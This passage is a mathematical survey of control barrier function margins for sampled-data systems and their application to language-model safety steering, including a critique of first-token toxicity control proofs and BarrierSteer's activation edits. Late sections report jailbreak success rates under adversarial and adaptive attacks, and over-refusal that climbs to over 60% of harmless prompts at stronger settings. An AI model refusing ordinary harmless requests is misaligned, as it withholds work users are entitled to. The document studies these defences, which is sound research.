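If $h(x_k) \ge 0$, neither term is negative for $s$ between 0 and $T$, so the state is safe throughout the period. At $s = T$ the second term is zero and $h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)h(x_k)$. The next sample is therefore safe, and the same argument applies to the next period.

This margin is at most half of $\nu_1$. The acceleration of $h$ is the speed times the change in $r$ per unit of distance, so $\eta \le l_2\Delta$. New filters still use margins of this type. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) computes a local second-order margin at every sample, and *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) starts from a second-order expansion of its barrier.

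All four margins rely on a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs and on $F$, $B$ and $\nabla h$ being locally Lipschitz. They differ in what else they need:

- The exponential margin $\nu_0$ and the global form of $\nu_1$ use a compact safe set, which guarantees that the Lipschitz constants and the top speed are finite. They also need $\alpha$ to be locally Lipschitz.
- The local form of $\nu_1$ needs its constants only over the states reachable within one period.
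- The reachable-set margin $\nu_2$ works for any increasing $\alpha$ with $\alpha(0)=0$, but someone has to compute the reachable set or a larger set that contains it.
- The second-derivative margin $\nu_3$ gives up the free choice of $\alpha$. The Lipschitz assumptions ensure that the second derivative of $h$ exists almost everywhere.

If the safe set is not compact, a global margin can be infinite. For this reason, Breeden and colleagues had to cap the rotation speed in their spacecraft example.

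### Why one strip shrinks with T and the other with T²

Take a linear $\alpha$ with slope $a$. Setting $a\delta = \nu_1$ gives $\delta = l_1T\Delta/a$, so a steep slope looks like an easy way to make the strip thin. However, $l_1$ includes $l_\alpha$, which is $a$ times the Lipschitz constant $L_h$ of $h$. Written out,

$$\delta_1 = \left(\frac{l_2}{a} + L_h\right)T\Delta.$$

However steep the slope, the strip is never thinner than $L_hT\Delta$, the most that $h$ could fall in one period at top speed.

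The second-derivative proof never requires the barrier condition between samples, so its margin contains no $l_\alpha$. The slope can therefore be $\gamma/T$, which grows as the period shrinks, and dividing the margin by this slope supplies a second factor of $T$:

$$\delta_3 = \frac{T}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{T}{2}\,\eta = \frac{T^2\eta}{2\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is the formula for the distance an object falls from rest in time $T$. Sampling ten times as often makes this strip a hundred times thinner, while the strip from $\nu_1$ becomes only ten times thinner.

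Breeden and colleagues calculated the global margins for a simulated unicycle that had to get around an obstacle of radius 10. The unicycle is a robot that drives at speeds of up to 5 and turns at up to 0.25 radians per unit of time. The physical margins below are the smallest that any choice of $\alpha$ could approach.

| Method | Controller margin, $T = 0.1$ | Physical margin, $T = 0.1$ | Physical margin, $T = 0.01$ |
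|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, $\nu_0$ | $1.3\times10^{50}$ | $1.2\times10^{42}$ | 420 |
| Lipschitz, $\nu_1$ | 570 | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| Reachable set, $\nu_2$ | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| Second derivative, $\nu_3$ | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

The first entry is huge because it has a large Lipschitz constant in an exponent. Dividing 570 by $T\Delta \approx 0.5$ gives $l_1 \approx 1{,}140$. Nearly all of that is $l_2$, so the exponent $l_2T$ is about 114. The robot itself isn't unusually dangerous, because $q$ can fall by at most 0.69 in one period according to the reachable-set calculation.

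Even a margin of 570 is unusable. The simulations used $\alpha(h) = h$ for the first three methods, which makes the physical margin equal to the controller margin. Since $h$ is roughly the distance to the obstacle, the filter would keep the robot about 570 units away. The simulated robot turned away from its target under $\nu_0$ and under both forms of $\nu_1$. In simulations with an added corridor 0.3 units wide, only the controllers with the second-derivative margin got through.

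### When can a controller afford the margin?

A strengthened condition is useful only if some allowed input satisfies it. Breeden and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the second-derivative method. Suppose there are positive constants $\Gamma$ and $m$ such that every safe state has an allowed input with

$$r(x,u) \ge -\Gamma h(x) + m.$$

The constant $m$ is slack. On the boundary, where $h = 0$, the inequality means that the controller can do more than hold $h$ steady: it can make $h$ rise at a rate of at least $m$. Let $M$ now be the global bound on the downward acceleration of $h$, in place of the curvature constant that had this name earlier. An input that satisfies the strengthened condition then exists at every safe state if

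$$T \le \min\left\{\frac{\gamma}{\Gamma},\; \frac{2m}{M}\right\}.$$

The first limit keeps the filter's gain $\gamma/T$ at least as large as $\Gamma$. The second is equivalent to $m \ge TM/2$, so it ensures that the slack covers the margin. For the unicycle at $T = 0.1$, the slack would have to be at least 0.13. If a system can only just hold $h$ steady at the boundary, then $m = 0$ and the theorem allows no sampling period.

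### Practical safety

Designers can also accept a weaker guarantee that lets the state leave the safe set slightly. In *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022) call a system practically safe if, for every tolerance $R > 0$, all sufficiently short sampling periods have an invariant set that contains the safe set and extends at most $R$ beyond it. Invariance here applies only at the sample times. They argue that violations between fast samples can be too small to detect, while the usual margins can produce very conservative behaviour and depend on constants that are hard to estimate.

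Their method also deals with the fact that the exact next state rarely has a formula. The designer works with an approximate step, such as an Euler step, and picks an input for which the predicted next state $\hat{x}_{k+1}$ satisfies

$$h(\hat{x}_{k+1}) \ge h(x_k) - T\alpha(h(x_k)),$$

with $T\alpha(h) \le h$ inside the safe set. The approximate step is one-step consistent if it differs from the exact one by at most $T\rho(T)$, where $\rho$ is an increasing function with $\rho(0) = 0$. Taylor and colleagues prove that Euler steps and other explicit Runge–Kutta steps have this property on any compact set, provided the dynamics are locally Lipschitz and the controllers are bounded.

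These errors don't pile up over thousands of steps, because the barrier condition also applies outside the safe set. From a safe state, the predicted next state is safe, so the true one has $h \ge -L_hT\rho(T)$. Once $h$ is negative, $\alpha(h)$ is negative too, and the predicted step raises $h$ by at least $T|\alpha(h)|$. The approximation error can reduce that gain by at most $L_hT\rho(T)$. Both quantities contain a factor $T$, but $\rho(T)$ also shrinks as $T$ does. For any fixed negative value of $h$, the gain therefore exceeds the error when $T$ is small enough.

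This argument requires $h$ to be Lipschitz near the safe set and to be below some fixed negative number at states a given distance outside it. Taylor and colleagues tested the method on simulated single and double inverted pendulums, with sampling periods from 0.5 down to 0.01 seconds. The largest distance from the safe set decreased once the sampling periods were short enough.

Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, prove a version that also covers the time between samples. They start with a controller $k(x)$ that meets the barrier condition in continuous time. Under a hold, the plant receives the stale input $k(x_k)$ instead of $k(x)$. If $k$ has Lipschitz constant $L_k$, $|\nabla h\cdot B|$ is at most $\lambda$ and the speed is at most $\Delta$, the stale input lowers the rate of $h$ by at most $\lambda L_k\Delta T$:

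$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h) - \lambda L_k\Delta T.$$

On the surface $h = -d$, the term $-\alpha(-d)$ is positive and pushes $h$ up. The enlarged set $h \ge -d$ is therefore forward invariant whenever

$$T \le \frac{-\alpha(-d)}{\lambda L_k\Delta}.$$

For a linear $\alpha$, the necessary enlargement is $d = \lambda L_k\Delta T/\alpha$, proportional to the sampling period $T$. The theorem assumes that $F$, $B$, $k$ and $\nabla h\cdot B$ are Lipschitz, that the bounds $\lambda$ and $\Delta$ hold on the enlarged set, and that the surface $h = -d$ stays within a limited distance of the boundary.

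A second theorem recovers the original safe set by adding a term $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}(\nabla h\cdot B)^{\top}$ to the controller, which pushes in the direction that raises $h$. It works for short enough periods if $\nabla h\cdot B$ is bounded away from zero on the boundary, because otherwise the input could have little or no effect on $h$ there. Pushing harder doesn't always help, because the push becomes out of date during the hold and raises the maximum speed at which the state moves. The inward pull on the rotating disc likewise had a maximum useful strength as well as a minimum. In the cruise-control simulation, the unadjusted controller violated safety at every sampling frequency shown when it started on the boundary, while the adjusted one stayed safe if it sampled fast enough.

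### When the layers are the real system

In a control problem, the sampled model approximates a plant that moves continuously, whereas for a transformer, the differential equation approximates the layers that actually run.

Safety between samples then drops out. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, isolate this part of the cost. They compare the values of $h$ at two consecutive samples, using the exact step, and add a buffer of at least the largest gradient of $h$ times the top speed times $T$. Without the buffer, their condition becomes the ordinary discrete-time one, which guarantees safety only at the samples. For a stack of layers that is the whole task. (The residual stream does take one real value inside each layer, after attention has added its update. Anyone who wants that value to be safe too has to count the two additions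 as separate steps.)

This doesn't remove the need for the second-derivative margin. In the proof above, the spare term $\frac{1}{2}\eta s(T-s)$ is zero at $s = T$, so the worst-case bound uses the entire margin just to make the next sample safe.

The value of $\eta$ does change. During a hold, the plant's velocity still changes with the state because only the input is frozen, whereas a layer freezes the whole velocity and moves the state in a straight line. The acceleration of $h$ then comes only from the curvature of $h$, not from changes in $F$. Putting that acceleration into $\nu_3$ gives the curvature margin already derived for Euler steps.

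Using the plant's own $\eta$ could give a false guarantee. For the rotation on the unit disc with no controller, both $\eta$ and the reachable-set margin are zero. A zero margin is enough for the plant, which stays on its circle, but not for the Euler steps, which leave the disc.

One-step consistency matters when a proof covers only the exact flow, as a continuous-time barrier theorem does. Taylor and colleagues establish safety for the approximate step and transfer it to the exact one. Their argument needs only a bound on the distance between the two, so it also works in the other direction. Suppose the field $F$ stays fixed for the duration of one layer, with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ and speed at most $V$. After time $s$, the velocity has changed by at most $\Lambda Vs$. Integrating over the step gives

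$$|x_{\text{flow}} - x_{\text{layer}}| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\Lambda V\tau^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tau\Lambda)\,G,$$

where $G = \tau V$ bounds the size of a layer update and $\tau\Lambda$ is the update's Lipschitz constant. If that constant is 1, the error bound is half the largest update, which is hardly a small correction.

With a linear barrier condition, the exact flow keeps at least a fraction $e^{-\alpha\tau}$ of $h$ over one step. The layers therefore satisfy

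$$h(x_{l+1}) \ge e^{-\alpha\tau}h(x_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}L_h\,\tau\Lambda\,G,$$

and from a safe start they never fall below

$$h = -\frac{L_h\,\tau\Lambda\,G}{2\left(1 - e^{-\alpha\tau}\right)},$$

provided that the condition and the bounds hold that far outside the safe set. For the drifting flow on the disc with $\tau = 1/32$, this floor is about $-0.06$, nearly twice as deep as the one obtained directly from the layers.

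The theorems on practical safety are also hard to apply to a transformer, because they guarantee safety for every short enough sampling period. An engineer can shorten a controller's period by using a faster computer, but a trained transformer's layer updates are fixed. Training a deeper model doesn't sample the same field more finely, since the new model has new weights. For a fixed stack, the step-size condition can therefore only give the slack that the updates, including any steering, must have at the boundary. This slack is the curvature margin for updates of their size.

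## Which barrier results for language models rest on continuous time?

Two barrier methods for language models take their safety proofs from continuous-time control. Silvestre and colleagues treat depth as time and steer one token through the layers. BarrierSteer (2026) treats successive tokens as time and edits the state at a single layer. Neither proof covers the model's finite steps, and the theorem from Silvestre and colleagues has a gap even in continuous time.

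### A steerable first token

The state $x$ consists of token vectors $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Silvestre and colleagues keep each vector on the ellipsoid $y^\top W y = 1$, where $W$ is a fixed positive-definite matrix. This constraint is their model of normalization, in which the map $\pi(y) = y/\sqrt{y^\top W y}$ rescales any nonzero vector onto the ellipsoid.

They also change the architecture. An ordinary model computes every token's update from its weights, but here a controller moves the first token with an input $u$. The idea resembles putting a safety prefix in front of the prompt, except that the controller keeps adjusting the prefix during the pass. The layer map is

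$$y_1(l+1) = \pi\big(y_1(l) + \tau u\big),$$

$$z_i = \pi\big(y_i(l) + \tau a_i(l,x)\big), \qquad y_i(l+1) = \pi\big(z_i + \tau m(l,z_i)\big) \quad (i > 1),$$

where $a_i$ is the attention output at position $i$ and $m$ is the feed-forward block. Normalization follows each addition, so this is a post-norm model.

Differentiating the map with respect to $\tau$ at $\tau = 0$ gives the differential equation:

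$$\frac{dy_1}{dt} = \Pi_{y_1}u, \qquad \frac{dy_i}{dt} = \Pi_{y_i}\big(a_i(t,x) + m(t,y_i)\big) \quad (i > 1).$$

The projection $\Pi_y$ removes the part of a vector that would take $y$ off the ellipsoid. The field is the simplified one from earlier, in which both blocks act on the same state. For small enough $\tau$, one layer and the flow over time $\tau$ differ by at most a constant times $\tau^2$. The paper doesn't calculate that constant or how small $\tau$ has to be, so the approximation doesn't give a numerical error bound for a real layer.

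### Why the barrier needs a second derivative

A classifier assigns a toxicity score $c(y_n)$ to the sentence that would result if the model predicted its next token from the last vector, $y_n$. The prompt doesn't change during a forward pass, so the score depends on $y_n$ alone. With a threshold $\theta$, the barrier function is

$$h(x) = \theta - c(y_n).$$

The input $u$ moves $y_1$, but $h$ depends on $y_n$, so $dh/dt$ doesn't contain $u$. No input can directly enforce the ordinary barrier condition. A driver has the same problem with the distance to the car ahead, because the brake changes the speed at once and the distance only later. In the transformer, the first token affects the last one through attention, so $u$ changes how the velocity of $y_n$ develops.

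The standard remedy is a second-order barrier. Define

$$h_1(t,x) = \frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha(h).$$

The barrier condition for $h$ is now $h_1 \ge 0$. To keep $h_1$ from becoming negative, the controller enforces a barrier condition on it as well, $dh_1/dt \ge -\alpha_1(h_1)$, with a second increasing function $\alpha_1$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dh_1}{dt} = \frac{\partial h_1}{\partial t} + \nabla h_1 \cdot F(t,x) + p(t,x)\cdot u,$$

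where $F$ is the motion of the tokens without input and $p$ is the gradient of $h_1$ with respect to the first token, taken along the ellipsoid. This time $u$ appears, and it has an effect wherever $p \neq 0$.

The safe set $S$ consists of the states with $h \ge 0$ and $h_1 \ge 0$ at depth 0. The main theorem makes two assumptions on an open region $D$ that contains $S$:

- The gradient of the toxicity score is nonzero everywhere in $D$ outside the interior of $S$.
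- At every depth and every state in $D$, small movements of the first token can change the velocity of the last token in every direction along its ellipsoid. In mathematical terms, the linear map from one to the other is surjective.

It concludes that $h$ is a second-order control barrier function for the differential equation. Where the gradient of the score is nonzero, the second assumption makes $p$ nonzero too. Because the paper puts no limit on the size of $u$, some input then raises $h_1$ as fast as necessary. Where the gradient is zero, the input has no effect, but $h_1$ equals $\alpha(h)$, which the proof takes to be positive and bounded away from zero. A steep enough $\alpha_1$ then satisfies the condition whatever the input.

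In a corollary, Silvestre and colleagues drop the surjectivity assumption and claim the result for almost every choice of the attention matrices. They conclude that controlling the first token is enough to keep the output below the toxicity threshold if the initial state lies in $S$. The paper contains no experiment and no theorem about a finite number of layers, and it leaves the controller's design to future work.

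### Almost every weight, or every state?

The corollary relies on a proposition that, for each depth and each state, surjectivity holds for all attention weights outside a set of measure zero, which may depend on the depth and state. A deployed model visits many states with the same weights, so the guarantee requires surjectivity to hold at every state for a single choice of weights.

The first statement doesn't imply the second. For each number $s$ between 0 and 1, almost every number $w$ in that interval differs from $s$. Yet no $w$ in the interval differs from every $s$.

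Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that the exceptional weights can depend on the state. In their follow-up to the first-token method, they explicitly assume surjectivity at the deployed weights, which someone has to certify on a chosen region.

That region cannot contain all of $S$, whatever the weights. From any state in $S$ where the score has a nonzero gradient, such as a point on the boundary of $S$, we can hold the other tokens still and move the first one to the position where $h_1$ at depth 0 is largest. This position exists because the ellipsoid is closed and bounded. The move leaves $h$ unchanged and doesn't lower $h_1$, so the new state is still in $S$. The derivative is zero in every direction at a maximum, so $p = 0$ and surjectivity fails there. The theorem's second assumption therefore can't hold for any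 model whose safe set has a boundary.

This alone doesn't prove that the controller fails, because $h_1$ may be well above zero at such states. But it can fail, as in this example. Let the tokens lie on the unit sphere, let $e$ be a fixed unit vector, and let the score be $c(y) = 1 + e\cdot y$ with threshold 1.5, so that $h = 0.5 - e\cdot y_n$. Let the feed-forward block output the constant vector $e$, and let the attention matrices be small enough that the attention output has length at most $1/2$. If $y_n$ starts at right angles to $e$, then $h = 0.5$. With $\alpha(h) = 3h$, this state is in $S$ for every position of the first token.

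While $e\cdot y_n$ is between 0 and 0.5, the part of $e$ along the sphere has length $s \ge 0.866$. The feed-forward block lowers $h$ at rate $s^2$, and attention can offset at most $s/2$ of that. So $h$ falls at a rate of at least $0.866 \times (0.866 - 0.5) \approx 0.32$, and the last token crosses the threshold within 1.6 units of time whatever the controller does. The corollary's assumptions all hold here, with $D$ the region where $h > -0.1$. The attention matrices that cause the failure form a set of positive measure, so the corollary is false as stated.

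An unlimited input doesn't help because it only makes the first token move faster. The token stays on its ellipsoid, so its effect on the last token is bounded. A corrected theorem would have to assume that this effect can outweigh whatever else pushes $y_n$ toward toxicity.

The test that Singh and colleagues propose for certifying surjectivity also needs a correction. It checks that the derivative matrix of the last token's attention output with respect to the first token has a nonzero determinant. With uniform attention and identity value matrices, the determinant is nonzero at every state. When the first token is at $(1,0)$ on the unit circle and the last is at $(0,1)$, however, the first token can only move vertically, and the resulting change in the last token's velocity is also vertical. That direction leaves the circle at $(0,1)$, so the projection removes the entire change. A valid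 test must use the map restricted to movements along the ellipsoids. The proof of the original proposition contains the same error with the same weights, although different weights would repair it.

### What would it take to transfer the theorem to layers?

Even a corrected version of the continuous theorem would need a barrier condition that accounts for how the weights change with depth. The function $h_1$ contains the vector field, and each layer has its own weights, so $h_1$ depends on $t$ as well as on the state. Silvestre and colleagues omit the term $\partial h_1/\partial t$ from their second-order condition. The omission is harmless if all layers share the same weights, but otherwise the condition needs the term to control the true rate of change of $h_1$.

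The definition of $S$ has a related problem, because it uses $h_1$ only at depth 0. A state can satisfy $h_1 \ge 0$ with the first layer's weights and violate it with the tenth layer's. A correct proof can instead show that $h_1(t,x(t)) \ge 0$ holds at each depth $t$, but the set of states that satisfy this condition changes with the weights.

For an actual stack, $\partial h_1/\partial t$ also depends on how we fill in the weights between layers. If the weights stay constant until the next layer, $h_1$ jumps when the layer changes and has no derivative there. If we interpolate, $\tau\,\partial h_1/\partial t$ is roughly the change in $h_1$ when layer $l+1$'s weights replace layer $l$'s at the same state. That change can be large even if each layer's update is small, because adjacent layers need not move the last token in similar directions.

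A layer-by-layer proof then needs two curvature margins. The first ensures that if $h_1 \ge 0$ at one layer, $h$ does not fall below zero at the next. The second ensures that $h_1$ stays nonnegative. The margin for $h$ is the one derived earlier for straight steps, plus an allowance because this model's layers also project back onto the ellipsoid.

The margin for $h_1$ is harder to obtain. The earlier one-step inequality needed no Lipschitz constant of $F$, but here $F$ is part of the barrier function. The gradient of $h_1$ involves first derivatives of attention and of the feed-forward block, and second derivatives of the toxicity score. Bounding how fast that gradient changes requires one more derivative of each, and a bound on how the weights vary with depth. The paper assumes a twice-differentiable score, which makes $h_1$ differentiable once but doesn't guarantee that the curvature constant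 for $h_1$ exists.

The unbounded input is another obstacle, because the sampled-data margins all assumed a bounded set of inputs. Singh and colleagues give a closed form for the smallest correction to a proposed input. Its size is the shortfall in the condition on $h_1$ divided by $|p|$. Because $p$ vanishes at some states in $S$, the correction can grow without limit near those states, so no single step size works for all states.

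A large input also turns a token less in a single layer than in the continuous flow. On the unit circle, a continuous controller that keeps pushing along the circle with strength $|u|$ turns the first token by $\tau|u|$ radians in time $\tau$. A single layer with the same initial push turns it by $\arctan(\tau|u|)$. For $\tau|u| = 1$, the flow turns the token by 57 degrees and the layer by 45. For $\tau|u| = 10$, the flow turns it by 573 degrees, which is more than a full circle, and the layer by 84.

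A transformer with finitely many layers also has a delay that the differential equation doesn't have. The input at layer $l$ changes $y_1(l+1)$, and attention in the next layer carries the effect to $y_n(l+2)$. The controller therefore can't affect the last token's state at the output of the first layer, and it has to choose each input by predicting the state two layers ahead. In continuous time, the delay vanishes and only the need for a second derivative remains.

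### Does newer work close the gap?

Singh and colleagues keep the same continuous model and ask for more than $h \ge 0$. They choose a clearance $\varepsilon > 0$ and a function that becomes infinite as $h$ falls to $\varepsilon$, for instance $V(h) = \log\big(h/(h-\varepsilon)\big)$. The controller enforces

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -\beta\big(V(h) - V(h_c)\big),$$

where $h_c > \varepsilon$ is a target level and $\beta > 0$ a rate. When $h$ is below $h_c$, the right-hand side is negative, so $V$ must fall and $h$ must rise. This gives $h(t) \ge \min\{h(0), h_c\}$, for suitable initial states and as long as the trajectory stays in the region where someone has certified the assumptions.

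They state that their model leaves out discrete depth and that the input is unconstrained and acts continuously, but their algorithm recomputes the input at separate times $0, \Delta t, 2\Delta t$ and so on. A finite step could take $h$ from above $\varepsilon$ to below it, where the logarithm isn't defined. They also calculate how large a disturbance the controller can tolerate, but only for disturbances that enter through the input to the first token. Discretization error affects the last token directly, so this calculation doesn't cover it.

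The clearance is still useful because it can allow for a difference between the layers and the flow. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes when conclusions about a differential equation carry over to a residual network. The network takes its weights from one fixed path $W(t)$, sampled at evenly spaced depths. If the activation function is continuously differentiable, the weights are bounded and the initial states lie in a compact set, then for any tolerance, some number of layers keeps every layer state within that tolerance of the flow.

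Combining the two ideas gives a conditional result for finite depth. Suppose $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L_h$ and the flow keeps $h \ge \varepsilon$. If every layer state is within $\varepsilon/L_h$ of the flow, then $h \ge 0$ at every layer. Neither work states this for a controlled transformer, and it doesn't follow directly from them, because the residual network in the approximation result has no attention or normalization. The controller would also have to be regular enough to form part of the vector field.

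More importantly, the result lets us choose the number of layers after fixing the weight path, which isn't possible for a trained model. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) makes the related point that bounded weights alone don't force the weight paths of ever deeper networks to converge to a common limit. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) shows that finite residual layers approximate a controlled flow under compactness and smoothness assumptions, but it uses this approximation to study training and has no barrier.

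### BarrierSteer: a continuous-time condition on tokens

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the continuous-time condition with time measured in tokens. It uses the state at layer 20 each time the model processes another token of its answer. In this subsection, $x_t$ is that state at token $t$, and $h$ is a small neural network trained to be nonnegative on safe states and negative on unsafe ones.

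Each token state takes the label of its whole response, so if a classifier labels a response harmful, every token state from it counts as unsafe. The 320 training behaviours yield about 2.75 million labelled states per model. By default, the method trains four such networks and merges their outputs into one smooth function that never exceeds the smallest output.

When $h(x_t) < 0$, BarrierSteer edits the state. It takes the observed movement since the previous token, $x_t - x_{t-1}$, as a velocity, with time step $\Delta t = 1$ and assumed dynamics $dx/dt = u$. It then finds the vector $u$ closest to that movement that satisfies

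$$\nabla h(x_t)\cdot u \ge -\alpha h(x_t),$$

and replaces $x_t$ with $x_t' = x_{t-1} + u$. The later layers run on the edited state.

The accompanying theorem assumes that $h$ is continuously differentiable and that, near the current state, the dynamics are Lipschitz and close to the finite-difference model. Its conclusion is that the safe set is locally forward invariant and that violations shrink exponentially. The proof treats $u$ as the velocity of a continuous motion lasting one unit of time and applies the comparison principle to get $h(x') \ge e^{-\alpha}h(x)$.

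That step needs the barrier condition to hold along the entire motion, but BarrierSteer enforces it only at $x_t$. It evaluates $h$ and its gradient there, then adds $u$ to $x_{t-1}$, where the motion starts. A smaller $\Delta t$ wouldn't help, because the model has no states between two tokens and rescaling $\Delta t$ only changes the product $\alpha\Delta t$ in the edit.

For a linear barrier, we can calculate the result of one edit exactly:

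$$h(x_t') = \max\big\{h(x_t),\; h(x_{t-1}) - \alpha h(x_t)\big\}.$$

If the previous state was safe and the current one isn't, the second term is positive, so the edited state is safe for any $\alpha > 0$. The usual Euler step from $x_t$ would guarantee only $(1-\alpha)h(x_t)$, leaving the state outside the safe set whenever $\alpha < 1$. The mismatch between the two points helps here because the edit discards the move toward the unsafe side and starts again from the previous token.

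If the previous state was also unsafe, the guarantee is weak. With $h = -1$ at both tokens and $\alpha = 0.01$, the edit moves $h$ to $-0.99$. With $h(x_{t-1}) = -10$ and $h(x_t) = -1$, the observed movement already meets the condition, so $h$ stays at $-1$ and the expected exponential shrinkage doesn't occur.

For a curved barrier, even a safe previous state isn't enough. If the gradient of $h$ has Lipschitz constant $M$, an active constraint gives

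$$h(x_t') \ge h(x_{t-1}) - \alpha h(x_t) - M|u|\left(|x_t - x_{t-1}| + \tfrac{1}{2}|u|\right).$$

The term with $|x_t - x_{t-1}|$ comes from evaluating the gradient at $x_t$ when the step starts at $x_{t-1}$, and the term with $\frac{1}{2}|u|$ is the usual error from treating $h$ as linear over the step. For example, let $h(x) = 1 - x^2$, with $x_{t-1} = -0.99$, $x_t = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. At $x_t$ the safe direction is left, so the edit is $u \approx -0.042$. Applied at $x_{t-1}$, which is already safe, this edit moves the state to about $-1.03$, past the left end of the safe interval $[-1, 1]$.

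Merging several barriers into one smooth function introduces curvature even if each barrier is linear, because the function rounds off the corners where the flat boundaries meet. The rounded boundary curves around the safe set, so a straight step tangent to it can leave the set.

Tran and colleagues don't claim a worst-case guarantee. They say that one update may leave the state outside the learned safe set, and that a finite dataset can't certify every state a model might reach. They add that a state can look safe at layer 20 and still lead to unsafe text, since the remaining layers and token selection come afterwards.

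### How well does BarrierSteer work?

Its practical results are much stronger than the theorem. Tran and colleagues measured the share of adversarial prompts that produced a harmful answer, using 80 harmful behaviours held out of training. On Ministral-8B, the average share over nine attack methods fell from 51.19% to 0.83%. Under an adaptive attack, which optimizes its prompts against the defended model, the share fell from 74% to 19.6%. On Gemma-2-9B, the share under adaptive attack fell only from 70% to 53%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs, so that improvement is uncertain.

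It is unclear which strength $\alpha$ produced these figures. The text gives 0.01, but the paper's fuller set of runs lists the Ministral and Gemma results under 0.1. At 0.01, Ministral's rates are 8.57% for the nine attacks and 61.33% for the adaptive attack, and Gemma's adaptive rate is 73%, slightly worse than with no defence.

The runs on Qwen2-1.5B show the drawbacks of a larger $\alpha$. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

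| Qwen2-1.5B | Success, nine attacks | Success, adaptive attack | Over-refusal | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.89% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.69 |
| $\alpha = 0.001$ | 0.20% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.72 |
| $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.66% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.65 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.06% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.24 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 0.00% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.80 |

The nine attacks almost stop working at the smallest $\alpha$. The linear calculation suggests that most of this protection may come from undoing the last move toward the unsafe side, which happens at any positive $\alpha$. But resistance to the adaptive attack depends heavily on $\alpha$, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ the model already refuses more than half of the harmless prompts. This model's GSM8K mathematics score drops from 24.94 to about 13 even at the smallest $\alpha$, although several competing steering methods cause a similar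 drop.

Detecting unsafe states doesn't explain the whole effect. On Gemma, Tran and colleagues used the same learned barrier to decide when to intervene but replaced the edit with a fixed one. The nine attacks then succeeded 12.5% of the time with one fixed edit and 18.2% with another, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer and 19.5% with no defence.

In another test, they trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm and merged them. Qwen2-1.5B's rate of harmful answers fell from 22.77% to 0.86% with neural barriers and to 2.89% with linear ones. The neural barriers do better in practice even though the linear ones have the better one-step guarantee, presumably because a curved barrier fits the boundary between safe and unsafe states more closely. The usefulness of a guarantee about the learned set depends on how closely that set matches the states that are actually safe.

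### A token filter without a differential equation

The token clock doesn't require continuous-time theory at all. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, describe CBF-LLM, the filter on next-token probabilities mentioned earlier, with a condition that is discrete from the start. Let $s$ be the text so far and $s'$ the text after adding a candidate token. The filter keeps the candidate only if

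$$h(s') \ge (1-\alpha)h(s), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and it rescales the probabilities of the tokens that remain. If $h(s) \ge 0$ and at least one candidate passes, the next text also has $h \ge 0$. No gradient or curvature margin enters, because the filter evaluates $h$ on the actual next state.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $h(s) = 0.8$, the filter rejects any token that would bring $h$ below 0.4, even if the text would still count as safe. This can block a sentence that begins with an insult and ends with a compliment, so Miyaoka and Inoue also propose testing several tokens at once. The guarantee again applies to the classifier's score, and they warn that a classifier trained on whole texts may score unfinished ones incorrectly.

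## Are the layers of a trained transformer close to the solution of a differential equation?

If the continuous flow is proven to stay at least a certain distance from unsafe states, the layers' states are also safe as long as they stay within less than that distance of the flow. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, bounded the gap between the layers' states and the flow for residual networks. Their bound depends on how much neighbouring layers differ, so it does not necessarily shrink as a network gets deeper.

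### The distance bound

Sander and colleagues write the network with an explicit factor of $1/N$:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \frac{1}{N} f(x_l, w_l), \qquad l = 0, \dots, N-1,$$

where $w_l$ stands for the weights of layer $l$. They compare it with a differential equation $dx/dt = F(t,x)$ that runs from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. Any smooth field will do, provided it agrees with the network at the depths of the layers: $F(l/N, x) = f(x, w_l)$. If $F$ has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ in $x$ at every depth, then every layer satisfies

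$$|x_l - x(l/N)| \le \frac{e^{\Lambda}-1}{2N\Lambda}\,C_N, \qquad C_N = \max\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}F\right|.$$

The maximum runs over all depths and over a bounded region that contains the trajectory. By the chain rule, the expression inside the maximum is the acceleration of the continuous trajectory, so this is the standard Euler bound from earlier with the acceleration written out. The velocity changes partly because the state moves, which gives the term $(\partial F/\partial x)F$, and partly because the weights change, which gives $\partial F/\partial t$. When $\Lambda = 0$, the bound becomes $C_N/(2N)$, and the field $F = at + b$ attains it.

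The $N$ in the denominator suggests that deeper networks come closer to their equations. But $C_N$ can grow just as fast. Neighbouring layers are only $1/N$ apart in time, so if we interpolate in a straight line between their updates, the field changes with depth at the rate

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial t} = N\big(f(x,w_{l+1}) - f(x,w_l)\big).$$

Unless neighbouring layers become more alike as $N$ grows, $C_N$ is proportional to $N$, and the bound stays where it was.

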